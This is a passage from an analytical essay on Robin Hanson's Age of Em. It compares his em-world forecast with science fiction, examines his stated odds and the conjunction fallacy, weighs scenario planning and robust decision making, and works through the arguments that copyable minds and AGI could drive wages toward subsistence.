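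| Healthy volunteers ask to be shut down soon after waking | Egan's novel | What the first ems say |
| Distant players can use quantum entanglement to coordinate without sending signals | Rajaniemi's novels | Physics experiments |
| Whoever runs a copied mind can reshape it | Rajaniemi's novels, as Farrell reads them | Proof that altered minds stop working |

Some of the novelists' ideas are as testable as Hanson's. For example, Gwern defends Rajaniemi's treatment of quantum coordination against readers who thought he had made an error about faster-than-light signals. But Egan did not predict that the first volunteers would dislike being copies, so he would not be wrong if they enjoyed it, whereas Hanson would be wrong if they hated it. Hanson also gives his reasons, so a critic can find the step that failed and work out which other forecasts depend on it.

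Rajaniemi and Hanson both limit the role of AIs built from scratch, but for different reasons. In Rajaniemi's novels, these AIs are so dangerous that people hardly ever release them. SelfAwarePatterns reports that he called this a useful device for keeping the story among human-like characters, not necessarily a prediction. Hanson left such AIs out of his main scenario because he guessed that a different technology would come first. Trained AI systems are now ahead, which counts against his guess but doesn't weaken Rajaniemi's novels.

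Farrell thinks Rajaniemi's books are especially useful because their societies have so little to do with their plots, which are mostly heists, so the story distorts the setting less. Wolfe, reviewing the series again in 2012, noticed the same separation between plot and society and thought it helped readers, who could take comfort in a boy detective chasing a master thief. The plot provides the familiarity that Cramer thought readers needed, so the setting can be strange. This has limits, however. The second novel spends more time on the Sobornost and less on a few sympathetic people, and the Strange Horizons reviewer found its politics harder to follow or care about.

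### What stories do to readers

Baum thinks Hanson's book would have been better if it were more like a story, because it would have been easier to read and might have reduced certain biases. On biases, he cites a study by Steinhardt and Shapiro of framing effects in messages about risk. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because of the wording, for example when a treatment is said to "save 90 percent" of patients rather than "lose 10 percent".

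Baum makes the suggestion cautiously, and Hanson's warning about detached detail is a reason against it, since a moving story can make a poor forecast persuasive. But part of what Baum wanted was only for events to be told in a better order, which an author can do without adding a hero or a chase. Hanson describes the creation of the em world in chapters 12 and 28, and Baum would have put it at the beginning.

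Cramer believed that science fiction prepares people for the future, despite his low opinion of its predictions, because readers get used to thinking about change. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson has recently made a similar claim. He says that people who read enough science fiction learn that the future could go many ways and that people can shape it, so they are better prepared for whatever comes.

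The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction*, is not so sure. The claim is psychological and testable, and he has seen similar claims do badly. His own research found that ethics professors behave about as well as other people of similar background. He also worries that stories distort readers' expectations, because authors need individuals whose actions matter and satisfying endings.

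His main example is the conscious robot. A robot that can suffer raises the stakes, and authors find it hard to portray one that acts conscious but isn't, especially on film. So nearly all fictional robots that talk fluently are conscious, whether or not real ones would be. One reader objected that Robinson had claimed only that fiction widens people's expectations. Most people assume today's AI systems are not conscious, the reader added, and fiction might at least make them less certain. Schwitzgebel agreed that this was a good point, but replied that the trope would still have come from the needs of the story, even if it happened to help.

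One reader noticed that fiction usually has a few AIs that last for years, while real AI systems are increasingly numerous and short-lived. Schwitzgebel agreed that a small cast is easier to write and usually more moving. Hanson wasn't writing a story, so he didn't need lasting characters. He concluded that at any given moment most ems (emulated human minds) would be spurs, copies made to do a short task and then end or retire.

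## Presenting one detailed baseline under deep uncertainty

Hanson presents his em world as a forecast rather than as fiction, so readers can fairly ask how likely it is, but there is no agreed way to estimate that.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), uses the policy analysts' term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or decision makers cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes the forces at work, which probabilities to put into it, and how good or bad the outcomes would be. Roulette does not involve deep uncertainty, because everyone at the table knows how the wheel works, the odds and the payout.

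People disagree about all three for ems. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes Caplan giving a "near-zero prior probability" to an economy that doubles every month, so he and Hanson have different models of growth. Nobody knows how likely ems are to arrive while there is still work for them to do. Caplan also doubts that ems would be conscious, so he values their world differently from Hanson.

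Lempert and colleagues conclude that any single story, or small set of stories, about the distant future is "bound to be wrong". Hanson would agree that his own story is wrong somewhere, and he has given odds on how wrong it is.

### Four claims with different odds

In a passage from the book that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson writes that if his key assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations. Without assuming they hold, he expects at least 10 percent.

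A much lower figure appeared in October 2016, when the host of the website Singularity Weblog introduced an interview with Hanson. The host called the em future dangerous and hoped it was as far from reality as Hanson himself had estimated, "1 in 1,000". According to Fitch, who interviewed Hanson about the same book, Hanson gave odds of less than one in a thousand that the forecast would be *completely* accurate. Most readers would take the host's figure as the chance that the em scenario will happen at all, but Hanson told Horgan that this chance was at least one percent.

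| Claim | Hanson's odds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Every part of the forecast is right | Less than 0.1% | Fitch |
| The em scenario happens | At least 1% | Horgan |
| The analysis is useful, whether or not its assumptions hold | At least 10% | Slate Star Codex |
| The analysis is useful, if its assumptions hold | At least 30% | Slate Star Codex |

These odds are compatible because a forecast can be useful without being right. For example, a reader can benefit from learning that copying would push wages down, even if Hanson's estimate of the final wage is off by half.

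The last two figures can also be used to estimate how likely Hanson thinks his assumptions are. He gives the book at least a 10 percent chance of being useful overall, and at least 30 percent if his assumptions hold. If it were useful only when they hold, their chance would be about one in three. If their chance is only 10 percent, futures where they hold contribute 3 of the 10 percentage points, and the book would also have to be useful in about 8 percent of the futures where they fail. Both calculations are rough because Hanson gives only minimums.

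These numbers are hard to check. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no reference class for the risk that AI destroys humanity. There is none for em economies either, so Hanson's percentages are personal judgements, though they do show readers how sure he is. On the website Daily Speculations, he says his book is unusually clear about its uncertainty because it gives overall odds near the start and qualifies particular forecasts throughout.

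### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose a book makes 20 independent claims, each 90 percent likely to be true. The book is probably wrong somewhere, because the chance that all 20 claims are true is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. But it is almost certainly right about most of them, since on average 18 will be true and there is a 96 percent chance that at least 16 will be.

Hanson says in *My Questions For Bryan* that his book makes hundreds of forecasts. If it made 300 independent forecasts, each would have to be nearly 98 percent likely for there to be even a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them came true. So the odds he gives against complete accuracy don't imply that he is unusually doubtful.

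But the forecasts aren't independent. Nearly all of them assume that ems are cheap and that their minds are hard to redesign, and many assume competitive markets. Hanson adds on Daily Speculations that they depend mainly on society not changing too much before ems arrive. Shared assumptions of this kind can change the result a great deal:

| How the 20 claims are related | Average number true | Chance all are true | Chance all are false |
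|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 90% likely | 18 | 12% | Almost zero |
| All true if one assumption holds and all false if it fails; the assumption is 90% likely | 18 | 90% | 10% |
| Each 90% likely if one assumption holds and all false if it fails; the assumption is two-thirds likely | 12 | 8% | 33% |

In the first two cases each claim is equally likely to be true, so the average number of true claims is the same, but the second book is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The third case is the most like Hanson's. Its average of 12 is misleading, because the book usually has either about 18 true claims or none.

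Shared assumptions also affect what a reader can learn from checking a few claims. In the first case, a reader who finds that one claim is true learns nothing about the rest. In the third, the reader learns that the assumption holds, which raises the chance of every other claim from 60 to 90 percent.

### Why detail persuades

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to be true but can make it seem more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with an imaginary woman named Linda, who was outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist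 bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people estimate how probable a description is by judging how well it fits the person. They also considered a more charitable explanation, that students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". To remove any reason for that reading, they asked a new group to rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When people were asked to choose which statement to bet on, the share making the error fell to 56 percent. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent still made the error on the rating scale.

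The experiment most relevant to Hanson used forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent, and the second's was 0.47 percent. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

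Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, then start from that high number and adjust it too little for the chance that the cause doesn't happen. Hanson's book is full of such steps, such as that given ems, wages fall, and given low wages, attitudes change. A reader who finds each step convincing can easily forget to ask how likely the first one is.

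Hanson does not make this mistake, since he gives the whole story far lower odds than its parts. Slate Star Codex acknowledged that he was not explicitly overconfident but thought the amount of detail implied overconfidence, citing two pages on how people in the far future might swear. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge probabilities.

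### How to mark hundreds of forecasts

Since any long list of forecasts will contain mistakes, Hanson asked critics to judge his average accuracy. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he proposed that a critic accept his premises and then score how well each forecast agrees with what simple, widely accepted academic theories imply, rather than whether the critic personally believes it. The critic would average the scores and compare the result with what tenured social scientists would achieve given the same task.

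This standard measures how faithfully Hanson applies existing theory. A forecast could meet it fully and still be false if the theory does not hold among ems.

In his answer for Econlib (2016), Caplan expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve, and to treat the copies as slaves. If so, he said, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details were wrong. Hanson could not see why, since an obedient em would still notice signal delays, for example, and employers would still save money by training one em and copying it.

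Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and gave his verdict on 23 passages in the Bet On It post *Hanson's Predictions*. He lowered his estimate to "only 80% wrong" but admitted he did not quite know how to score the exercise.

Hanson then did his own count. He set aside four passages, one that Caplan had said he couldn't judge and three where he thought Caplan had misread him or quibbled over a word. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted 7 and rejected 12. Hanson attributed half of the rejections to Caplan's belief in robot-like ems. The same marks give very different results depending on how one counts them:

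| Way of counting | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's count | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Leaving out three passages that Caplan called "very vague, but ok" | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Marking the six "robot-like" disagreements as correct, as Hanson does | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Leaving those six out instead | 6 of 13 | 46% |

Vague passages are a problem for this kind of scoring. For example, the claim that larger cities "could allow great increases in social complexity" is hard to get wrong. Caplan also accepted the claim that an em economy would grow much faster than today's, and Hanson counted this as agreement. But Caplan took "much faster" to mean a few extra percentage points a year, while Hanson means doubling every month or so. A fair test would give more credit for precise forecasts. Hanson has designed scoring rules that do this for prediction markets, but they require a probability for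 each forecast, and he mostly qualifies his forecasts in words.

Five pages are also a small sample. Even if both men had agreed on every mark, Hanson's 63 percent would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, because it is based on only 19 passages. The true margin is wider because passages on the same page tend to be right or wrong together.

Caplan was right that one premise can affect many forecasts. Hanson identified six rejections that rest on Caplan's picture of obedient ems working for rich human owners, and two more, about product variety and how much wealth humans keep, bring the total to eight of the twelve. This shows only that the premise matters. Hanson had the better evidence on whether it is true. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none suggested that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan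 for citations because Caplan had not yet given any.

### Several scenarios instead of one

Companies that plan far ahead often write several contrasting scenarios. Paul Schoemaker's 1995 article *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends this as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision. Schoemaker gives the example of Newton Baker, the US secretary of war, who thought the idea of aeroplanes sinking battleships so absurd that he offered to stand on a battleship's bridge while a general tried to bomb it.

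The planner first lists the basic trends and the main uncertainties, then combines them into different futures. For ems, two uncertainties might be whether governments can limit copying and whether owners can reshape a copied mind. The possible answers combine into four worlds. Hanson's baseline and the world of Rajaniemi's Sobornost both have free copying, but minds are hard to change in Hanson's baseline, while rulers can reshape them in the Sobornost's world. Comparing the four worlds shows which forecasts depend on these uncertainties. Near-subsistence wages require free copying, but the speed of light limits conversation equally in all four.

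Hanson complains, in a passage Baum quotes, that building one straightforward scenario "seems taboo among many professional futurists today", who prefer a modest number of story-like scenarios. Baum, who knows the field, has found futurists open to many approaches and sees no reason for them to reject Hanson's.

Writing several scenarios also has drawbacks. An author who divides the same effort among four worlds can describe each in only a quarter of the detail, and all four may still miss what happens. Imagining extremes also does not always make people more open-minded. Schoemaker reports in his notes that, in one of his own experiments, people who had to think of reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes became *more* certain because they found the reasons unbelievable.

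Managers can also ignore a good scenario. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) describe an early set of scenarios that a small group of planners in London wrote for the oil company Shell. One anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but the planners had not involved enough of the company's top leaders, and nobody acted on it.

Some people who write single stories accept that several would be better. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, describes the book's one detailed story as an illustration. According to the page, ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, because an outcome is predictable when almost all paths lead to it. Checking whether almost all paths lead to the same outcome would be a good test of Hanson's forecasts too,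 but someone would have to write the other stories.

### Choosing actions that work in many futures

Lempert and colleagues use far more than four scenarios. In their method, robust decision making, computers generate hundreds to millions of them, each combining one guess about how the world works with one strategy people might adopt. The analyst looks for a strategy that does reasonably well across most of these futures, by the standards of people with different values, even if it is the best in none of them. The computer then searches for futures in which that strategy fails, and the analyst tries to improve it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, stresses that the method is meant to improve decisions, not predictions.

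The 2003 study tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Its fixed near-term strategies included staying on the present course, slightly speeding up environmental effort and launching a crash programme. None of the fixed strategies was robust. The strategy the study eventually identified as robust, "Safety Valve", let later decision-makers adapt as they learned more.

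Suppose a plan built around Hanson's baseline is worth 100 if his em world arrives and 10 if it doesn't, while a flexible plan is worth 70 either way. The first plan is better on average only if the em world is more than two-thirds likely, and none of Hanson's odds comes near that. If nobody can agree on a probability, a planner can compare regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result possible in the same future. The flexible plan's regret is at most 30, while the other plan's can reach 60.

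Hanson gives a reasonable reply in his AI safety research proposal, *AI as Software Broad Analysis* (2015), which accepts that people prefer robust solutions but warns that "robustness can be expensive". If the em world arrives, the flexible plan gives up 30 for protection that nobody needed. The more a plan gives up for such protection, the more useful it is to know which futures are likely.

The two methods can also work together. A computer can generate a million em futures only after someone has specified what to vary and how wages, copying and hardware costs affect one another. Hanson's book supplies a first version of those relationships. A robustness test could also check his advice. For example, his 1994 suggestion to own shares and property would work well both in his em world and in a future without ems, but it would fail if ems took their human owners' wealth, as Baum expects.

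### What a baseline does for other writers

Describing one world in detail exposes contradictions. A short sketch can include minds that run a million times faster than ours and friendly conversation between them across a continent, but Hanson's calculation of signal delays rules out that combination.

A detailed baseline also gives other people something definite to change. When Caplan replaced Hanson's ambitious ems with obedient ones, both could argue about which forecasts in Hanson's book still held, which a vague prediction that ems would transform society would not have allowed. Baum valued the book for this reason, despite its strained passages and excessive detail, and called it a rich baseline for future study.

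The main danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or picture one sees. Later writers who adjust Hanson's scenario may keep his office jobs, clans and markets only because they were already there. His round numbers make this worse, because readers are more likely to remember that the em economy doubles every month than the range he chose that figure from.

Hanson discusses alternatives only briefly, near the end of the book, so readers have to work out most variations themselves. A second baseline by someone with different views would help more, since Baum thought other authors would often reach different conclusions on the same topics.

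## Competition and subsistence wages as the default assumption

Much of Hanson's picture of em life depends on wages falling close to the cost of running an em. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that pay falls to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson points out that most humans before industry, and almost all animals that have ever lived, lived near subsistence. Modern workers are an exception, which he expects to end because ems can be copied.

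### Why farmers stayed poor

In farming societies, output depended mainly on land, which was fixed, and on labour, which could grow. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek writes this as *Y* = *A* × *F*(*T*, *L*), where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labour. In a simple version, *Y* = *A* × √(*T* × *L*), quadrupling the number of workers on a village's land only doubles the harvest, so each worker produces half as much.

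In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which here is half of *A* × √(*T*/*L*). While the wage is above subsistence, families raise more children, so *L* grows and the wage falls. If it drops below subsistence, hunger cuts the population and the wage recovers. A better plough that doubles *A* doubles wages at first, but the population then grows until it is four times as large and wages return to their original level.

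After the Industrial Revolution, technology and capital grew much faster than the number of workers, so labour became the scarce input. Korinek notes that wages rose along with output, which increased roughly 20-fold in the advanced countries.

Ems would come from factories, so labour could again grow as fast as anyone wanted. The explanation for low pay in farming societies depends on fixed land, but em wages would fall even if land were unlimited, as long as people could profit by making another worker. Suppose an em's hardware costs $5,000 a year to rent and the em can earn $8,000. Whoever pays for a copy can gain up to $3,000 a year, so investors keep ordering copies until the gap closes.

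Subsistence also means something different for ems. A farmer always needs about the same amount of food, but an em costs less to run as computers get cheaper. Em wages could therefore keep falling without making ems worse off, even to a level at which a human would starve.

### The lawyer who keeps saying yes

The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay shows why workers might agree to be copied even as wages fall. She agrees to a copy if it would find its life worth living. She keeps her own job and belongings and doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so her answer depends only on what the copy could earn. She keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

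Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 and three of them are willing to be copied. The first stops when pay falls to $90,000 and the second at $60,000, but the third continues until everyone's pay is $20,000. There are now more contract lawyers than ever, but most are copies of the third, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs. The average lawyer's attitude to copying doesn't affect the final wage, because copies of one capable person who accepts low pay can supply the whole market. Hanson thought the same would happen in trades that no upload had learned yet, since a copy could borrow money to pay for its training.

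Copying could stop before wages reached subsistence if no capable em thought life at that pay was worth living. Hanson accepted that few productive people today would work for so little. But those few could make many copies of themselves, and lenders would look for them because they were the most likely to repay.

He did not expect this selection to produce the poorest possible ems. Those who copied themselves just because they liked company would eventually run short of money, and those too reluctant to copy themselves would be outnumbered. The most successful would spend money only on what kept them productive, including some leisure.

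### The wage rule

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage in each type of job must fall to the cost of renting and running an em's hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

Suppose the hardware for an em's whole career costs $100,000 and training costs $500,000. Ignoring the last part of the rule, an em who is never copied must earn $600,000 over a career. With ten copies, each must earn $150,000, and with 10,000 copies, each must earn $100,050. The training that makes a human surgeon expensive would add almost nothing to the price of an em surgeon copied that many times.

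Ems would therefore earn similar wages in very different jobs. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects most of the extra pay for being clever, healthy or good-looking to disappear, because employers could copy the best workers as easily as any others. He concludes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

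The last part of the rule, the cost of attracting a rival, matters because a clan without competitors could charge far more than its costs. Even with competitors, the best clan can charge for being better than the second best. Hanson estimates this advantage in Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the revised edition. If abilities follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above average, and the second best is about 0.15 lower. Using the spread of today's wages, he calculates that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median, but only about 3 percent more productive than the runner-up.

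In the example with 10,000 copies, a 3 percent advantage would be worth about $3,000 per em over a career, or 60 times each copy's share of the training cost. Hanson calculates that an em could instead use this advantage to take an extra 20 minutes of leisure in a ten-hour working day. He considers this an underestimate, partly because real differences in ability may be larger at the extremes.

The book claims that almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans were competing and 1,000 useful mind tweaks were available. If every tweak worked on every mind, employers would have a million combinations to try. Wages could still be well above subsistence, since an em at the top of that range could spend three-quarters of its pay on things other than hardware and utilities.

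Other figures are lower, such as Hanson's guess, in reply to a reviewer, that ems would typically live 10 percent above subsistence. The lower and higher figures may be compatible, because an em also needs hardware when it isn't working. An em that works half of each day could earn twice its hardware cost during those hours and still have almost nothing left over. Such an em would be poor in the economic sense, though Hanson stresses that ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain.

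### When machines help workers and when they replace them

For two centuries, workers have feared that machines would lower their wages, but wages have mostly risen. Hanson's 1998 growth model, introduced earlier for its forecast of an economy that doubles every 18 months, shows how machines could still lower wages despite that history.

In the model, doing one job well makes the other jobs more valuable. A computer that keeps a builder's accounts complements the builder's labour by making the builder more productive, while a machine that can lay bricks replaces that labour. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs in order, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage over them.

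At any time, there is a borderline job that humans and machines can do at the same cost. The human wage is the cost of renting a machine multiplied by the human advantage in that job. If a human does the job ten times as well as a machine, the human earns ten times the machine's rent. While computers do few jobs, the borderline moves towards jobs where the human advantage is much larger, and wages rise with the economy. Once no such jobs are left, wages fall with the price of computers.

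The change could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Jobs are ranked by how large an advantage humans have over machines, and the advantage three-quarters of the way up the ranking is three times the advantage a quarter of the way up. Machines then go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. If wages later halved every two years along with computer prices, a worker who began at ten times human subsistence would fall to subsistence in less than seven years.

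Human wages can still rise in Hanson's model if some customers insist on a human, perhaps for status. In his main example, human labour's share of output falls from 25 percent to zero and the economy doubles every 18 months. If the share falls only to 5 percent, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. Even if that drop in labour's share happened overnight and cut wages by four-fifths, they would recover in about five and a half years.

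### What newer models add

More recent work mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything human workers can, but it asks the same question about wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. That replaces some workers, but it also encourages investment in machines and buildings, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages depend on which happens faster, as the four simulations show:

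| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise nearly as fast as output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
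| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but the hardest ones only slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse before machines can do every task, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that are left. When there are too many workers for those tasks, some have to do work that machines also do, for a wage equal to the cost of using a machine. In the last scenario, investment eventually makes the remaining human tasks valuable enough to employ everyone again.

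The wage "collapse" in Korinek and Suh's model is milder than the one in Hanson's. Korinek and Suh keep the price of machines constant, so wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there, whereas in Hanson's model wages keep falling because computers keep getting cheaper.

Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, brings the model closer to Malthus, because the economy can keep building machines but can't make more of the resource they need. If that resource receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after about 25 years human labour is no longer scarcer than capital.

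*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses the same kind of limit to predict human wages. In a farming society, wages couldn't stay below human subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarce. If AIs can replace the missing workers, labour doesn't become scarce, and the lowest possible wage depends on the energy an AI needs. Barnett expects new technology to hold wages up for some years, perhaps many, but not forever. He gives a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century.

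A common reply is that humans will always have a comparative advantage, meaning that they will gain by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading with machines for the rest. Barnett and Korinek both accept this but point out that it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay well. Korinek notes that horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some work, but that the combustion engine made them much less valuable.

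How much people will pay for human work is harder to predict. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human print, but their bids for the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks people may similarly pay for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis, even if machines do the rest of the work.

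Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, expects such jobs to take only a small share of spending. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once people had all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed tiny.

Hanson's model depends on the same question, since human wages rise in it only if human-only work keeps a steady share of spending. Nobody has good data on this. Imas also said that any effect of AI on employment across the whole economy is hard to see so far. That fits the first phase of Hanson's model, but employment would look much the same now if the second phase were never coming.

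### Could ems keep their wages up?

Hanson's result for ems requires several conditions besides cheap copying. Anyone must be able to enter the market with new workers, enough ems must be willing to be copied, and they must not agree to keep wages high. Governments must fail to limit copying, and the era must last long enough for selection to work.

Entry depends on hardware. Hanson's model assumes that computers keep getting cheaper, but a chip's rent also depends on what people can earn with it. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were available. As models improved, the same chip could do more valuable work. If factories couldn't keep up with demand, em wages could therefore stay high, but ems would be no richer because they would pay the extra money to the chips' owners.

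The supply of willing copies is a smaller problem, since a few capable volunteers would be enough. Creators might not need volunteers if, as Caplan argues on Econlib (2016), they could enslave the ems they made. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replies that he had read up on the economics of slavery and still found no reason to think all ems would be slaves. But even if Caplan is right, competing slave owners would make more copies until a worker's output barely covered the cost of its hardware.

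A wage agreement between em clans would be unusually fragile, because a single clan that broke it could fill every job in the trade, while each strikebreaker in a human strike can fill only one. Small groups of clans might still manage it. Hanson calculates that if the best two clans agreed on wages but competed with the third, the best could take 30 extra minutes of leisure a day instead of 20, and the second-best could take 10 instead of none. These gains hardly change the general result.

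Agreements within a clan are harder to explain. Once a clan has paid for training, each copy has a reason to accept any job that pays for its hardware. In the earlier example, the copies would bid their wages down from $100,050 to $100,000, and the clan would never recover the $500,000 it spent on training. Hanson answers on Overcoming Bias that each copy would sign a contract to pay the clan part of its wages, and that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt.

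A reader objected that an em might have to choose between breaking the contract and ceasing to exist. A single defector could undercut everyone else and then copy itself. The reader concluded that ems would always live on the edge of survival, with no room for leisure or for turning down jobs. Hanson is right that clans would need some way to recover their training costs, but that doesn't prove they would find one. His scenario needs clans to compete with each other, which keeps wages low, while the copies within each clan don't compete, so that the clan can pay for training. So loyalty or enforcement would have to work within clans but fail between them.

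Governments could do more than clans to keep wages up. A minimum wage would help ems who had jobs, but Hanson told io9 that the higher it was, the more eagerly business owners would evade it with hidden copies of themselves. If the legal wage were five times the hardware rent, each hidden copy could earn a profit of four times its rent. Cautious countries would also lose business to the few places that allowed unlimited copying, and Hanson expects those places to soon dominate the world.

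This is a good argument against limits in one country, but a worldwide limit wouldn't have to be perfect. A few hidden ems would not push down everyone's wages, and the huge, hot cities that Hanson describes would be hard to hide. Governments could check on chip factories and power stations without reading anyone's mind. The main difficulty would be getting every important country to agree, when each could grow much faster by breaking the agreement. Korinek and Suh find a similar trade-off in their model, where slowing automation helps workers but reduces society's output by a growing fraction.

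Selection would also need time, though not much. Suppose one em in 1,000 is willing to work at subsistence wages. If these ems double in number every month while the number of other ems stays the same, they are the majority after ten months. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, which would be long enough. The shift could be much quicker if they also took over hardware from ems who wanted higher pay.

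### Falling birth rates

The strongest historical evidence against a Malthusian future is that people in rich countries have become much richer and now have fewer children. If extra income always led to more children, their populations should have grown enormously. Caplan calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans over several centuries, though he thinks it would work for minds that people can copy.

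In 1994, when some European populations were already declining, Hanson called the problem a temporary aberration. He argued that human desires evolved in conditions where they led to large families, and that those conditions have changed within a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, which is too fast for evolution to follow. Eventually, people who want many children should outnumber those who don't, provided they pass on that wish. His example was the Hutterites, a religious group in North America that had averaged nine children per family for a century.

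By a rough calculation, if one person in 1,000 belonged to such a group, all its children stayed and kept the same habits, and the rest of the population stayed the same size, the group would be the majority within about five generations. But children of large families often leave the group or have smaller families themselves. Hanson recognised that people also get their values from outside the family, but he doubted that these influences could counteract selection forever. He may be right, but "temporary" could mean centuries, so today's birth rates cannot show whether he is.

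His argument about ems could hold even if he is wrong about humans. Parents support a child for about twenty years, and the child then keeps its own wages. An investor who pays for an em could start collecting repayments almost at once, so even people who don't want descendants would have a reason to make more ems. Human population growth also depends on what large numbers of people want, because no couple can have a billion children, whereas em population growth could depend on what a handful want. Low birth rates are good evidence that prosperity alone doesn't make people have more children, but they tell us little about how many ems investors would make if the ems repaid them.

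Hanson didn't expect ordinary humans to return to subsistence soon. In 1994 he thought the economy would soon grow faster than people could have babies, so wealth per person would have to rise, at least until someone invented artificial wombs or resources ran short.

### The wages of copies and the incomes of owners

Low em wages would not necessarily make humans poor. After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan summed up their agreement for Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. Wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, but humans would also have income from land, shares and the machines themselves.

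This difference might not show up in national statistics. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger fraction of world income in the em era than they do now, but ems would spend most of their wages on hardware, so much of the money would soon go to the hardware's owners.

Averages could be just as misleading. Suppose two people each earn $60,000 a year in wages, and one also gets $20,000 a year from shares. If machines then cut both wages to $1,000 and multiply income from shares by ten, the shareholder has $201,000 and the other person has $1,000. Their average income has risen from $70,000 to $101,000, but the person without shares can no longer afford to eat. Hanson says in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* that humans must buy assets before they lose the ability to earn wages. He told io9 that those without assets might or might not receive charity.

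Even humans who own capital could end up with a shrinking share of the economy if they spend their dividends, though they could still grow richer every year. In Hanson's 1998 model, human incomes rise rapidly if humans keep a fixed share of all capital. At his growth rate of 45 percent a year, their incomes would be about ninety times higher after a decade. But they can keep that share only if they reinvest as much of their income as everyone else does. Trammell argued in the Patel interview that whoever saves the most will eventually hold most of the wealth. He was thinking of people who always want more machines or want to explore the universe, but a clan of thrifty ems could do the same.

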